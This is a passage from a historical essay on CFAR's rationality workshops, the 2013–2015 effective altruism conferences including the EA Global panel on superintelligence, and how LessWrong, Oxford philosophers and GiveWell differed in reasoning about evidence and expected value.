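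One of the techniques was "Murphyjitsu", named after Murphy's law. You take a plan, imagine the specific ways it is likely to fail, change the plan to prevent each one, and rehearse the new response in your head. Muehlhauser, who attended in March 2013, used it on his sleep. He was sleeping well only one or two nights a week, partly because he stayed late at the office or at his girlfriend's and was then too tired to go home to his good mattress. In a follow-up session, Salamon helped him go through what went wrong. He decided never to stay out past 12:30, and asked other people to send him home if they saw him after that. He left a jacket at the office in case the walk was cold. He also decided that a taxi was worth the money, and rehearsed calling one in his head. Afterwards he slept well almost every night.

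Another technique, double crux, which CFAR was using by 2016, is for two people who disagree and both want to find out who is right. Suppose one donor wants to pay for research on AI safety now and another wants to wait. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the funding if it turned out to be wrong. The first donor may believe that useful research is possible before anyone knows how advanced AI will work. If the second donor doubts this, but would fund the research if persuaded of it, they share a crux. They can then stop arguing about how dangerous AI is and check whether any existing research would still help with a different kind of machine. Karnofsky and Tallinn had reached roughly this point in their 2011 debate, though they had no name for it.

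Neither technique involves much theory, and LessWrong's readers could have learned both from a blog post. In the comments on Galef's announcement, one reader asked why CFAR taught in person at all, and how it could rule out the good feeling that people have after any self-help course. A participant in the January workshop answered that most of the value had come from meeting the instructors and other students, and that a five-minute conversation had completely changed their attitude to nutrition and exercise. Another reader proposed an experiment that CFAR does not seem to have tried. CFAR would sell some places at a discount without saying whether the buyers would get the real course or impressive-sounding platitudes, then compare the two groups' achievements a year later.

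### Effective altruists at the workshops

CFAR taught some of its classes at the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit. Geoff Anders of Leverage Research ran the event and had attended a CFAR workshop the previous July. He believed that many of CFAR's techniques could each make a person at least 10% more effective, though he gave no evidence for that figure. According to CFAR's later report, he reasoned that if every effective altruist left the summit with one technique, the movement would achieve significantly more.

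Holly Morgan, who worked for The Life You Can Save, a charity that grew out of Singer's book, described a class at a CFAR workshop on "delegating to yourself". It taught people to treat their future selves as colleagues, and to put off a task only if a later self would do it better, for example because she would know more or be nearer the supermarket. Otherwise each self may leave the task to the next, much as bystanders at an accident each wait for somebody else to help. This advice would be as useful to someone raising money for bed nets as to a researcher at MIRI.

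That December, CFAR asked for donations in a post called *Why CFAR?*. It wanted to build a community of competent people who formed accurate beliefs, wanted to do good, and would solve important problems "whatever the important problems turn out to be". The staff planned a two-day alumni workshop on accurate belief and effective altruism, and a reunion and a directory to help alumni find partners in business and philanthropy. They also listed closer connections with effective altruists among their main goals for 2014. About 100 people came to the reunion.

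Effective altruists who read the post were interested but not all convinced. One doubted that CFAR did as much good as GiveWell or the Centre for Effective Altruism, which worked on doing good directly. Someone replied that if a gift to CFAR turns two careless donors into careful ones, it does twice as much good as the same gift to the charity they will then support. A third commenter pointed out that GiveWell and the Centre were also recruiting careful donors, and quickly, so CFAR had to meet a much higher standard. The argument for CFAR also assumes that the workshops taught people to give well, but one reader believed they contained little about that.

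CFAR worked most closely with MIRI in the summer of 2015. From 7 to 26 July it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows programme, which gave MIRI nearly three weeks to get to know potential researchers. Open Philanthropy had doubts about CFAR's management and thought it had improved little in two years, but made a possible exception for this programme, which it understood to have been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". This is probably the clearest case of CFAR bringing people into AI work, because the hires could be counted. But applicants to the programme were already interested in AI risk, so it is mainly evidence that CFAR could help turn that interest into a job.

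### The new focus of 2016

On 3 December 2016 CFAR announced that it would now aim explicitly at AI safety. *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon 2016) argued that the field was short of good thinking rather than of people who said they supported it. Salamon reasoned that nobody yet had opinions about AI that would make it safe if everyone copied them, so spreading the staff's own opinions would not help much. CFAR would instead teach general thinking skills to the fairly small number of people working on existential risk. Salamon listed AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works.

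She called this "Brier-boosting", after the Brier score, which measures how accurate a prediction is. The score is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Jonah Sinick, the former GiveWell analyst, pointed out in the comments that lower scores are better, so boosting a score would make it worse.

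His more serious complaint was that if an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million, their scores differ by only about 0.02, even though the second person was far more wrong. He preferred a logarithmic score, which penalises the second person much more heavily. That difference matters to people who worry about unlikely catastrophes.

Most of the objections were about independence. One alumnus wrote in the discussion of *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. They supported teaching rationality but were very sceptical about much of MIRI's work. Another reader agreed that AI safety was important but feared that participants would feel even more pressure to accept the community's view of it. This reader thought CFAR should get participants to think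 the issue through for themselves, and would have preferred a second organisation, as when Open Philanthropy split off from GiveWell.

A lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 minicamps said he would probably stop his donations. He thought that teachers who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to keep only the methods of reasoning that supported that worry, and would find it hard to notice if they did. Nobody can check whether the danger from AI has fallen as easily as someone working on global warming can check the temperature.

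Salamon replied to another commenter that CFAR would keep running the general workshops and put about as much work into them as before, because it valued having an independent rationality community and needed the fees. In a second post nine days later, she promised that instructors would give students all the information they would want, even if the staff thought some of it misleading. Galef and Smith had joined in 2012 intending to create an organisation that was neutral between causes, and Salamon admitted in the post that she thought she had dealt badly with them over this. Galef stepped down as president at the end of the year to run a spin-off that would have no opinions on AI.

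Her admission makes it hard to see CFAR before 2016 as either a neutral school or a recruiting office for MIRI. At least two of its founders wanted a neutral school, while Salamon had started from the problem of getting people to think clearly about AI.

### Did the workshops move people?

One LessWrong reader summed up the usual view of CFAR's effect as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk). Defenders of the new focus could point to the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who had both attended workshops before they helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which held the conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015. But Tallinn had been arguing with Karnofsky about AI safety in 2011, a year before CFAR opened, so a workshop cannot have introduced him to the subject, though it may have helped him to organise something.

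CFAR mostly studied whether participants changed after its workshops. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by Keys, compared what participants said about themselves shortly before a workshop and about a year later. It covered workshops from February 2014 to April 2015. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 (69%) filled in the second. Their average age was just under 27.

Keys expressed the changes in standard deviations, which show how large a change is compared with the ordinary differences between participants.

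| What participants reported | Change after a year |
|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects effectively | +0.45 |
| Emotions helping rather than hindering | +0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | +0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 |
| Happiness | +0.19 |
| Satisfaction with friendships | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Income | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) |

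These gains are modest. A rise of 0.36 would move an average participant to about the 64th percentile of the group as it was before the workshop. Participants also said they found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before.

The study found no sign of better reasoning, although it was too small to be a good test. In one question, Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop, 34% of participants got it right, and afterwards 43% of a different group did, which could easily be chance.

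The study had no control group, so some participants might have improved anyway, for example if they had signed up during a difficult period. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, but a larger one would have meant finding people who wanted to come and making them wait a year. Keys thought such improvement was unlikely to explain most of the change, because conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at that age. He was more worried that workshops had taught people which answers sounded good. Planning for obstacles, which the instructors had told everyone to do, showed one of the largest gains.

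Even if the workshops caused all of these improvements, the study would not show that the workshops drew anyone to AI risk or effective altruism, because it did not focus on participants' impact on the world. In *Metrics and Milestones*, its grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, CFAR promised to track this impact partly by recording major changes of plan that participants reported after a workshop. Such reports would not show whether participants would have changed their plans anyway.

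In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the very long-run future, and whom it expected to have an unusually large impact. Respondents named up to four things in their lives that had most increased the good they could expect to do. A little under half of the 867 answers had a clear connection with effective altruism or neighbouring communities. The rest included family and temperament.

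The respondents also rated 34 organisations, publications and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered them, and Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points. The most helpful influences received about 40 times as many points as the least helpful, but none, including CFAR, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours, received more than a tenth of the total. CFAR's own contribution was hard to separate because it ran several programmes jointly with MIRI. When respondents named one of these programmes among their top influences, Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between the two organisations.

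These ratings come from people who ended up in the work, and leave out anyone who attended a workshop and went back to an ordinary job. Most of the joint programmes also date from 2018 or later, when AI risk was already an established cause within effective altruism.

A longtime LessWrong reader who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2014 recalls that people who had been to CFAR routinely said its main benefit was socialising with other alumni. The follow-up study offers little support for this, since satisfaction with friendships hardly changed and participants did not report significantly more people they could confide in. But the study did not measure whether participants had met a future colleague or donor, or had come to take someone else's cause more seriously. Those outcomes would have mattered most for bringing the communities together, and they could have occurred without making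 participants any happier with their social lives a year later.

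## What happened at the conferences of 2013 to 2015?

At the end of June 2013, Holly Morgan of The Life You Can Save was in San Francisco to give a talk on the English effective altruist groups. The LessWrong notice for the talk, *Meetup* (2013), described a movement spread between "two very specific places". GiveWell, CFAR, MIRI and Leverage Research were in the Bay Area, and 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute and Morgan's charity were in Oxford. Three days later she went to the first Effective Altruism Summit. Within about two years the movement was holding conferences on three continents.

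| Meeting | Dates | Place | Organiser | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Summit | 30 June–6 July 2013 | Oakland, California | Leverage Research | 60 to 76 |
| Good Done Right | 7–9 July 2014 | All Souls College, Oxford | Andreas Mogensen | – |
| Effective Altruism Summit | 2–3 August 2014 | Berkeley, California | Leverage Research | 175 expected |
| EA Global | 31 July–2 August 2015 | Mountain View, California | Centre for Effective Altruism | over 400 |
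| EA Global | August 2015 | Oxford | Centre for Effective Altruism | about 300 expected |
| EA Global | August 2015 | Melbourne | Centre for Effective Altruism | about 100 expected |

### The 2013 Summit

The guests spent the week in one house, with another down the road for sleeping. In her diary of the *Effective Altruism Summit*, Morgan counts 75 people besides herself. Muehlhauser (2013) told MIRI's supporters in *Greetings from the Executive Director* that there were more than 60. Perhaps some people came for only part of the week.

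On the first day, eight organisations introduced themselves. Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save raised money for the poor, Effective Animal Activism worked on animal charities, and 80,000 Hours and THINK advised and recruited people. The other three were MIRI, CFAR and Leverage. Of the eight, only MIRI worked mainly on AI, but CFAR had grown out of it, and Leverage had drawn over half its early members from the same circle.

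GiveWell was not among the eight, but Yudkowsky must have learned Karnofsky's views on existential risk at this Summit. He mentioned in January 2014 that he had learned them at a Summit, and this was the only one held by then.

Peter Singer spoke by Skype that evening about building a movement. According to Morgan's summary, he said that the drowning child argument needs only one charity with proven results, and that GiveWell had found one in the Against Malaria Foundation. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that aid works, but it couldn't be used to argue for MIRI. Singer also told his listeners to avoid infighting.

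Peter Thiel, a technology investor who had given money to MIRI and Leverage, spoke the next evening. He argued that the world gains more from inventing new technologies than from copying existing ones. Morgan asked him why technological progress was good at all, since it had also led to factory farms. He replied that moving resources from globalisation to technology would be good for everyone, including people in poor countries. Taken at face value, his theory counts against GiveWell's top charity, which hands out bed nets, an existing technology, where they are scarce. Jaan Tallinn, another of MIRI's donors, also gave a keynote, according to the references in *Effective Altruism Global* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

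Everyone also attended eleven of CFAR's classes, so people who had come because of malaria or factory farming spent much of the week learning from rationalists. Muehlhauser had just written an essay sorting effective altruists' causes into four "focus areas." He told MIRI's supporters that effective altruists should cooperate even though they disagreed about causes.

### Good Done Right

In July 2014, Andreas Mogensen held a three-day conference at an Oxford college for moral philosophers and economists. 80,000 Hours' *Good Done Right* calls it the first academic conference on effective altruism. Practical Ethics' *Call for Registration* listed the topics, from people's obligations in an unequal world to the ethics of careers, with existential risk last.

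Stafforini's *Good Done Right* reconstructs the programme after the conference website disappeared. The Future of Humanity Institute had announced that four of its people would speak, about a third of the eventual speakers. Nick Beckstead talked about how a long-run perspective can help in choosing causes, and Bostrom about "crucial considerations". Not all of the institute's speakers talked about extinction; Toby Ord's subject was moral trade. None of the talk titles mentions AI, and about half the talks were on poverty or on how to set priorities in health care.

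Rachel Glennerster, an economist who studied poverty programmes, described the discussions in *Where economists can learn from philosophers and effective altruism*. One was about how to count cash a programme gives away. If a charity gives a family $100, economists often leave the $100 out of the programme's costs, because the donor's loss is the family's gain. An audience member objected that $100 is worth much more to a poor family than to the donor, so the transfer should count as a benefit. Ord pointed out that a donor who is good at choosing charities could have spent that $100 on something else, so it should count as a cost. Glennerster came away thinking economists were lazy to assume that the two effects cancel out.

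Ord's moral trade is an exchange between people with different values. In Glennerster's example, Anthony is a vegetarian who cares deeply about animals and also thinks poverty is a problem. Beatrice cares passionately about poverty and wouldn't much mind giving up meat. She becomes a vegetarian, and in return he donates to poverty relief. Each does more good, by their own standards, than they could have done alone for the same sacrifice. The idea suited a movement whose members disagreed about causes, because people can trade without settling who is right.

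Glennerster belonged to Giving What We Can and was sympathetic to effective altruism. Her account of the conference does not mention AI, although AI was one of the movement's concerns.

### The 2014 Summit

Three weeks later Leverage held its second Summit, this time in two parts. The first was a week-long retreat, which was meant to be as intimate as the 2013 meeting and filled up early. The second was the Summit itself, which lasted a weekend. *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014) said that the organisers expected 175 people and especially wanted newcomers who were not yet working on effective altruism full time.

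The list of organisations sending people included most of the previous year's groups and now also GiveWell, the Future of Humanity Institute and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households in East Africa. Thiel spoke again, according to Timelines Wiki.

A ticket to the Summit cost $600, with discounts for people who could not afford it. One reader thought this sounded like a lot given what else the money could do, and another replied that most conferences cost more than $2,000. Someone who had attended in 2013 recommended going over donating the ticket price to an effective charity.

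The announcement on LessWrong said that rationality and work against existential risk belonged to the movement "more than ever". An almost identical announcement for effective altruists omitted that sentence. The organisers were evidently tailoring the announcement to LessWrong's readers, so the sentence is weak evidence that the movement had changed, but it does show that Leverage wanted rationalists to come and expected existential risk to attract them.

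### EA Global at Google

In 2015 the Centre for Effective Altruism took over the event, renamed it EA Global, and held it three times in one month. Google let the first and largest use its name and campus. Melody Guan reported in the Huffington Post that over 800 people applied and more than 400 came, about a fifth of them from outside the United States.

The organisers chose roughly equal numbers of core members, people with looser ties, and people who were new or just curious. That implies about 130 newcomers, well over the total attendance of the 2013 Summit. One newcomer, an Oxford student called Rune Kvist, had discovered effective altruism a month earlier. Joey Savoie, who had considered himself an effective altruist since 2011 and gave away everything he earned above $10,000 a year, was surprised to meet so many beginners. He suggested holding separate introductory and advanced events.

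Julia Wise, another early effective altruist, was excited and nervous about meeting people she knew from the internet. In *10 years of EA Global* (2025), she recalls someone presenting a vision of local groups all over the world.

Kaufman's index of the talks, *EA Global Videos* (2015), lists about thirty sessions in California. Three were mainly about existential risk: a talk by Bostrom called "Astronomical Stakes", a panel on superintelligence, and a session on how to make a difference to such risks. Global poverty and animal advocacy had one session each, with three speakers. Karnofsky had a session on Open Philanthropy. Most of the rest concerned no single cause, and included sessions on careers, the media, running a local group and life as an effective altruist.

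By this count AI took up a small part of the weekend. But the most famous speaker, Elon Musk, was on an AI panel, which Guan called the centrepiece of the conference. The journalist Dylan Matthews called it the "most hyped event", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). Matthews complained in his Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), that AI was displacing global poverty as a cause.

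Amy Labenz, who ran the 2016 conference, called the panel an "AI side event" in *Review of EA Global 2016* and wrote that the organisers had never intended the 2015 conference to focus on AI. But she began working on EA Global only in 2016, and Muehlhauser and Soares, in *Grants and fundraisers*, had told MIRI's supporters before the event that Musk was the keynote speaker. Labenz also admitted that the team had featured him prominently in its marketing. Whatever the organisers intended, this made people likely to remember him.

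### The panel on superintelligence

Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute chaired the panel on 1 August. The panelists were Musk, Bostrom, Berkeley computer science professor Stuart Russell, and Nate Soares, who had just succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI.

Musk said that AI researchers were racing to build superintelligence "without wondering what's going to happen if they succeed". He considered AI the biggest existential risk by a fairly wide margin, and thought it was coming much faster than people realised. In January he had given $10 million for AI safety research.

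Russell argued that his own field, AI research, should change its goal from building smart machines to building systems that benefit humanity, just as doctors practise medicine to heal people. On this view, safety is part of doing AI well, and a university department could accept that without believing anything in particular about human extinction.

Bostrom caused a misunderstanding by saying that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk, rather than "medium" or "high". Matthews and others apparently took him to mean that a catastrophe was improbable. Guan, too, wrote that research on AI safety might do an extraordinary amount of good "even if the actual chance of catastrophe is low". A member of MIRI's staff asked Bostrom about it afterwards. According to MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), he had meant that any one person in the audience was very unlikely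 to save the world from AI, and he compared working on the problem to volunteering for a presidential campaign. A single volunteer almost never decides an election, but the result is still important and uncertain.

MIRI set out its position in Guan's article, which does not quote Soares. It thought a catastrophe was highly likely if AI research continued unchanged, but much less likely if the field took up safety work. If it had thought the risk very unlikely, it would have turned to other research. It compared a donation to saving each month for a child's education, not to buying a lottery ticket. Saving is sensible even though no single payment decides the child's career.

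This was a reply to the argument from tiny probabilities, which Karnofsky had rejected in 2012 and MIRI's leaders had disowned even then. But the comparison with savings works only if the payments accumulate, and Karnofsky had doubted that MIRI's research was making any cumulative progress.

Before the conference, Dewey used an EA Forum post, *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI question*, to collect questions for the panel. Most people who replied already took the risk seriously and wanted to know what to do about it. One asked whether someone with technical skills should become a safety researcher or earn money to donate to MIRI. Another suggested applying for a job at a group like MIRI and telling it how much you would donate if it turned you down, so that the group could decide whether it needed money or people more. Others asked whether governments should start coordinating, and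 why there was so little discussion of delaying or stopping AI development.

Immediately before the AI panel, the audience heard about poverty from Jacquelline Fuller, who directed Google's philanthropy. It spent $100 million a year on education, development and renewable energy, according to *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a response to Matthews by Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Fuller described using satellite pictures to find thatched roofs, a sign of poverty, so that GiveDirectly would know where to send money. She also described sensors that show which village wells still work. People working on poverty could check whether money had arrived or wells had water, while the AI panel was discussing machines that did not yet exist.

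Kaufman gave a talk called "Why Global Poverty?" in the poverty session. Because of a miscommunication, he wrote it in the two hours beforehand. In the animal session, Jacy Anthis spoke for Animal Charity Evaluators, and Nick Cooney of The Humane League and the philosopher Jeff Sebo also spoke. When he was a schoolboy, Anthis had asked Felicifia's members about careers.

The other two conferences attracted much less attention. Melbourne had a session on worms and a panel of philosophers that included Singer. The Earthbound Report (2015), a blog by an outsider who compared preparing for dangerous AI to preparing for zombies, pointed out that the press would always find Musk and superintelligence more exciting than worms. One effective altruist who went to the Oxford conference, and cared very little about AI at the time, later recalled no discontent there like that which followed the conference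 at Google in California. He thought this was partly because people who worried about AI tended to move to the Bay Area, where the AI companies were. If so, the Google conference made the movement as a whole look more concerned with AI than it was.

### The dispute over meat

Much of the argument after the California conference was about the food. The organisers had promised the movement's animal activists that it would all be vegan, but told them a few days beforehand that there would be some meat. According to Kaufman's *Meat at EA Global* (2015), the ordinary queues had mostly vegan food and no meat, and people who really wanted meat could get it in a separate area.

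Kelsey, who wrote the blog The Unit of Caring, argued that the conference should not have served meat. She thought people who disagree deeply can still work together if they respect each other's strongest preferences, and that organisers should not simply give way to whoever is angriest. She also distinguished between letting people do something and officially sponsoring it, since an activist could put up with other people eating meat but not with the movement buying it for them.

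Kaufman agreed with her principles and thought the organisers had met them. He imagined effective altruists holding a conference in 1915, when some of them would have been campaigning against alcohol. The organisers could serve drinks as usual, serve them in a separate area, let people bring their own, or ban them. He preferred the separate area, because it respected the campaigners without declaring that everyone agreed with them. Kaufman didn't drink and sympathised with the temperance movement, so he was not just defending his own habits.

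In Aceso Under Glass' *Food Choices at EA Global* (2015), another attendee explains that she at first thought the organisers had got it right but changed her mind. She thought hardly anyone would have complained if the organisers had said that meat was too expensive, and that people objected because giving it up for moral reasons would imply that they were doing wrong the rest of the week. She still thought that some people needed meat, and she could not have eaten enough of the vegan food herself without upsetting her stomach. She proposed an experiment in which everyone who ate meat would get either real meat or the best imitation, without being told which, and would then rate it and guess which it was.

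Animal advocates also objected that the conference fell on the same weekend as an annual animal rights conference. In an October 2015 EA Forum thread, *Has their been an evaluation of the impact of EA Global yet?*, a commenter wrote that some of them felt snubbed, and reported rumours that a few newcomers had left the movement. In 2016 the Centre served only vegetarian and vegan food. Labenz acknowledged that many effective altruists did not think changing their diet was an effective way to reduce suffering, but said many also saw a meatless menu as a basic gesture of respect.

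### What came of the meetings?

Tyler Alterman, who ran EA Global in 2015, argued that people share ideas, change their minds, and find recruits and donors much more easily in person. Many attendees at Google skipped talks to continue their conversations with one another.

Little was recorded about what the conferences achieved. Savoie had come to find staff for Charity Science, which raised money for the charities GiveWell recommended. The commenter on the EA Forum, who had friends there, reported that it had made at least one hire through the conference and probably found more funding. He knew of no formal evaluation, and thought that after the excitement the movement had gone back to working as it had before. Someone who went to the Melbourne conference knowing nobody wrote ten years later that many of the people in the group photograph had become colleagues and close friends.

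The Centre collected better figures in 2016, when about 1,000 people came. Of the roughly 90 who answered a survey a week later, 14%, or about 13 people, said the conference had significantly changed their life plans. Labenz warned that those who replied may have been the ones it had affected most.

The meetings probably changed some people's minds about which causes to support. The same commenter, who attended the 2014 Summit, thought it had done so, though he did not say which causes gained. At a conference, a donor to malaria charities could spend an evening with someone from MIRI without first deciding to read about AI, which was much less likely to happen online.

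The large decisions about AI, however, do not seem to have depended on EA Global. By the time Musk spoke with Bostrom and Russell there, he had already given his $10 million, Open Philanthropy had contributed to the same research grants, and Muehlhauser had left MIRI for GiveWell. Karnofsky later listed a different conference, on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015, among his reasons for taking AI risk more seriously.

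## How did LessWrong, Oxford and GiveWell differ in how they reasoned?

In 2013 several effective altruists held a video call about how to compare the movement's organisations. Someone proposed a single evaluation to rank them all, but the group soon decided that this would be extremely difficult. Ozzie Gooen, who was on the call, concluded in *Navigating the epistemologies of effective altruism* (2013) that many of the organisations were effective by their own standards of evidence but not by one another's.

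Some of Gooen's examples were about values. He thought GiveWell was reluctant to look at animal charities because its founders cared much less about animals than about people. His insect example was different. Brian Tomasik's calculations made helping insects look like a fantastic opportunity, and the main objection Gooen had heard was that the idea seemed silly, not that Tomasik had made a mistake. In cases like this, LessWrong's readers tended to distrust their sense of what is silly, GiveWell's staff tended to distrust the calculation, and the Oxford philosophers wanted to know which premise was false.

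### Probabilities on LessWrong

LessWrong's readers learned to revise their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, P(E | H) is the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the chance of seeing it whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 charities are excellent, and a test passes 80% of the excellent ones and 10% of the rest. Then 8 excellent charities and 99 others pass. A charity that passes has an 8 in 107 chance of being excellent, or about 7.5%, up from 1% before the test.

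Readers who reasoned about AI risk this way did not have to wait for AI researchers to agree with them or for anyone to build a dangerous machine.

LessWrong's writers published their arguments as blog posts and relied on readers' comments instead of peer review. Many also had a low opinion of academic philosophy. In 2011 Muehlhauser, who had spent thousands of hours reading academic philosophy, argued in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* that it was one of the last places to look for answers to new problems. He complained that philosophers rely on intuitions without knowing how the brain produces them, and keep reinterpreting dead authors. He preferred cognitive science and AI, partly because nobody can write a confused concept in a programming language. Bostrom was one of the few philosophers he exempted from this criticism.

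A later post, *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn't*, cited scores out of 3 on a short reasoning test. People with graduate training in philosophy averaged 1.32, spectators at a fireworks display 1.53, and people at a LessWrong meetup 2.69. The comparison favors LessWrong, since people who go to a rationality meetup probably enjoy such puzzles and may have seen these before.

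Muehlhauser also complained that Yudkowsky's best ideas were scattered over hundreds of posts in a private vocabulary. In the comments, a professional philosopher described sending Yudkowsky's long paper on decision theory to five of the world's leading specialists. Those who replied had clearly missed the main idea, and the philosopher blamed the paper. But isolation may have had advantages. Another commenter quoted David Chalmers, who thought that small communities with their own distinctive assumptions help philosophy make progress.

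### The experiments that failed

The Sequences drew heavily on experimental psychology, and many of that field's results began to fail replication soon after Yudkowsky finished writing. In one famous experiment from 1996, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo", walked more slowly down a corridor. In 2012 a team in Brussels repeated the experiment, timing the walkers with infrared beams, and found a difference only when the experimenters expected one.

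Findings like this had encouraged LessWrong's readers to believe that small cues constantly influence people, and that someone who knew about them could resist them. The failures cast doubt on parts of the Sequences and on much more of what readers wrote in imitation of them. Some older results have held up well, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it.

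Yudkowsky's readers knew Bayes' rule but underestimated how often a striking published result was wrong. By that rule, passing a test is weak evidence that a charity is good if bad charities often pass too, and publication is weak evidence that a result is true if the journal often prints false ones. Many of these readers later became keen critics of bad statistics.

The case for worrying about AI did not depend on these experiments. But Yudkowsky had also used psychology to explain why other people ignored the danger, and that explanation is weaker if the psychology is unreliable.

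### Premises and objections in Oxford

The Oxford philosophers were also willing to follow an argument to an odd conclusion, but they were used to writing for journal referees, who expect authors to state each premise and answer the known objections. When Toby Ord argued with Karnofsky in 2011, he mentioned that he, MacAskill and Beckstead were philosophers in their day jobs and had studied decision theory. He also referred Karnofsky to a paper Ord had published.

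"Probing the Improbable", which Ord wrote with two colleagues, is about reports that declare something safe. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster given such a mistake is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

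Ord thought that the possibility of error should raise a very low estimate of danger, such as that of an expert who is almost certain that AI is safe. Karnofsky thought that it should lower the estimate when somebody promises an enormous benefit, which counts against a donor who is confident that a small grant will make AI safer. These views are compatible, because in both cases doubt pulls an extreme estimate back towards what one would otherwise have believed.

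Oxford philosophers also applied probabilities to moral theories. Someone might be 60% confident that only people alive now matter and 40% confident that future people matter just as much. Bostrom and Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. The delegates for future people would probably win some money for preventing extinction, but not all of it. A donor who instead weighted the value each theory gives an outcome by the theory's probability might spend everything on preventing extinction, because the future could contain so many people.

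Philosophers who reason this way do not expect measurement to settle the important questions. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford professor, told a student conference for effective altruists that evidence has limits and that most of what we ought to care about lies beyond them (Greaves 2020). But much of what effective altruists read never went through academic review. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics Part 1* complains that many of the movement's central texts come from young authors with no advanced degree in the subject and little scholarly work.

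### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill had founded, relied on a factual premise that it had hardly checked. In 2010 MacAskill defended a charity that treated children for intestinal worms. A well-known set of health estimates put the cost of deworming at $3.40 for each year of healthy life gained. The charity spent 74% of its money on deworming. MacAskill argued that even if it wasted the rest, the cost would be about $4.60 ($3.40 divided by 0.74), which was still excellent, so donors did not need to know what the other 26% achieved.

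Karnofsky quoted this in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). MacAskill had allowed for waste, but not for the possibility that the $3.40 figure was wrong. Karnofsky thought donors who relied on rough estimates like this were making a basic mistake, even when an estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

His simplest example was a choice between two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly pick the second. A beer-rating website accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average rating, which was 3.66 at the time. A beer with three perfect reviews then scores only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

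Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for charities. The donor starts with a prior, a belief about how much good such donations usually do, and then receives an estimate for one charity. If both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, the best guess is an average of the two, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. Variance measures uncertainty, so the less certain figure counts for less.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. The result depends on how rough the estimate is:

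| Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Best guess after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the error is as large as the estimate. The adjusted value of an estimate X is then X/(X² + 1), so an estimate of 100 has an adjusted value of about 0.01, which is lower than that of an estimate of 10. Karnofsky used this to answer both Pascal's mugging and the argument that charities working against extinction are the best ones if they have "any imaginable probability of success".

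Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, just as they should expect someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next. He said Giving What We Can had been making such adjustments informally since before its launch. But he thought Karnofsky was wrong to use a normal curve for extreme cases, because it makes very large values almost impossible. If a few actions do thousands of times as much good as the average one, a donor should discount large claims much less. The dispute over AI risk depends heavily on how often such actions occur, and experience with ordinary charities is little help in estimating that.

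Karnofsky replied that Giving What We Can's recommendations seemed to follow the published health estimates exactly, and that it had published nothing on how reliable those estimates were. Ord accepted that the estimates played a dominant role and said he would love to know more about their accuracy. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that staff soon investigated and found major errors in the source of the estimates. The errors had made deworming look about 100 times as cost-effective as it was, so MacAskill's $4.60 should have been more than $400. GiveWell still went on to recommend deworming charities, but not because of that figure.

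The weak point in Karnofsky's method is the prior. A beer website can use the average of its own ratings, but nobody has a list of how much good each donation does. Karnofsky relied on his intuition, and admitted that doing so can be an excuse for believing what one wants. Muehlhauser later wrote about a related problem called the optimizer's curse. Anyone who compares many rough estimates and picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Muehlhauser's article and Karnofsky's together as earlier attempts at a solution.

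Amodei did not want donors to use his formula to pick charities. He thought maximising expected value was fine as a goal but often misleading as a procedure, like trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on earth. He also doubted he would ever have to choose in practice between an existential risk charity and a poverty charity. The existential risks he took seriously in 2011 were mainly asteroids and nuclear war.

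### Beckstead and elite common sense

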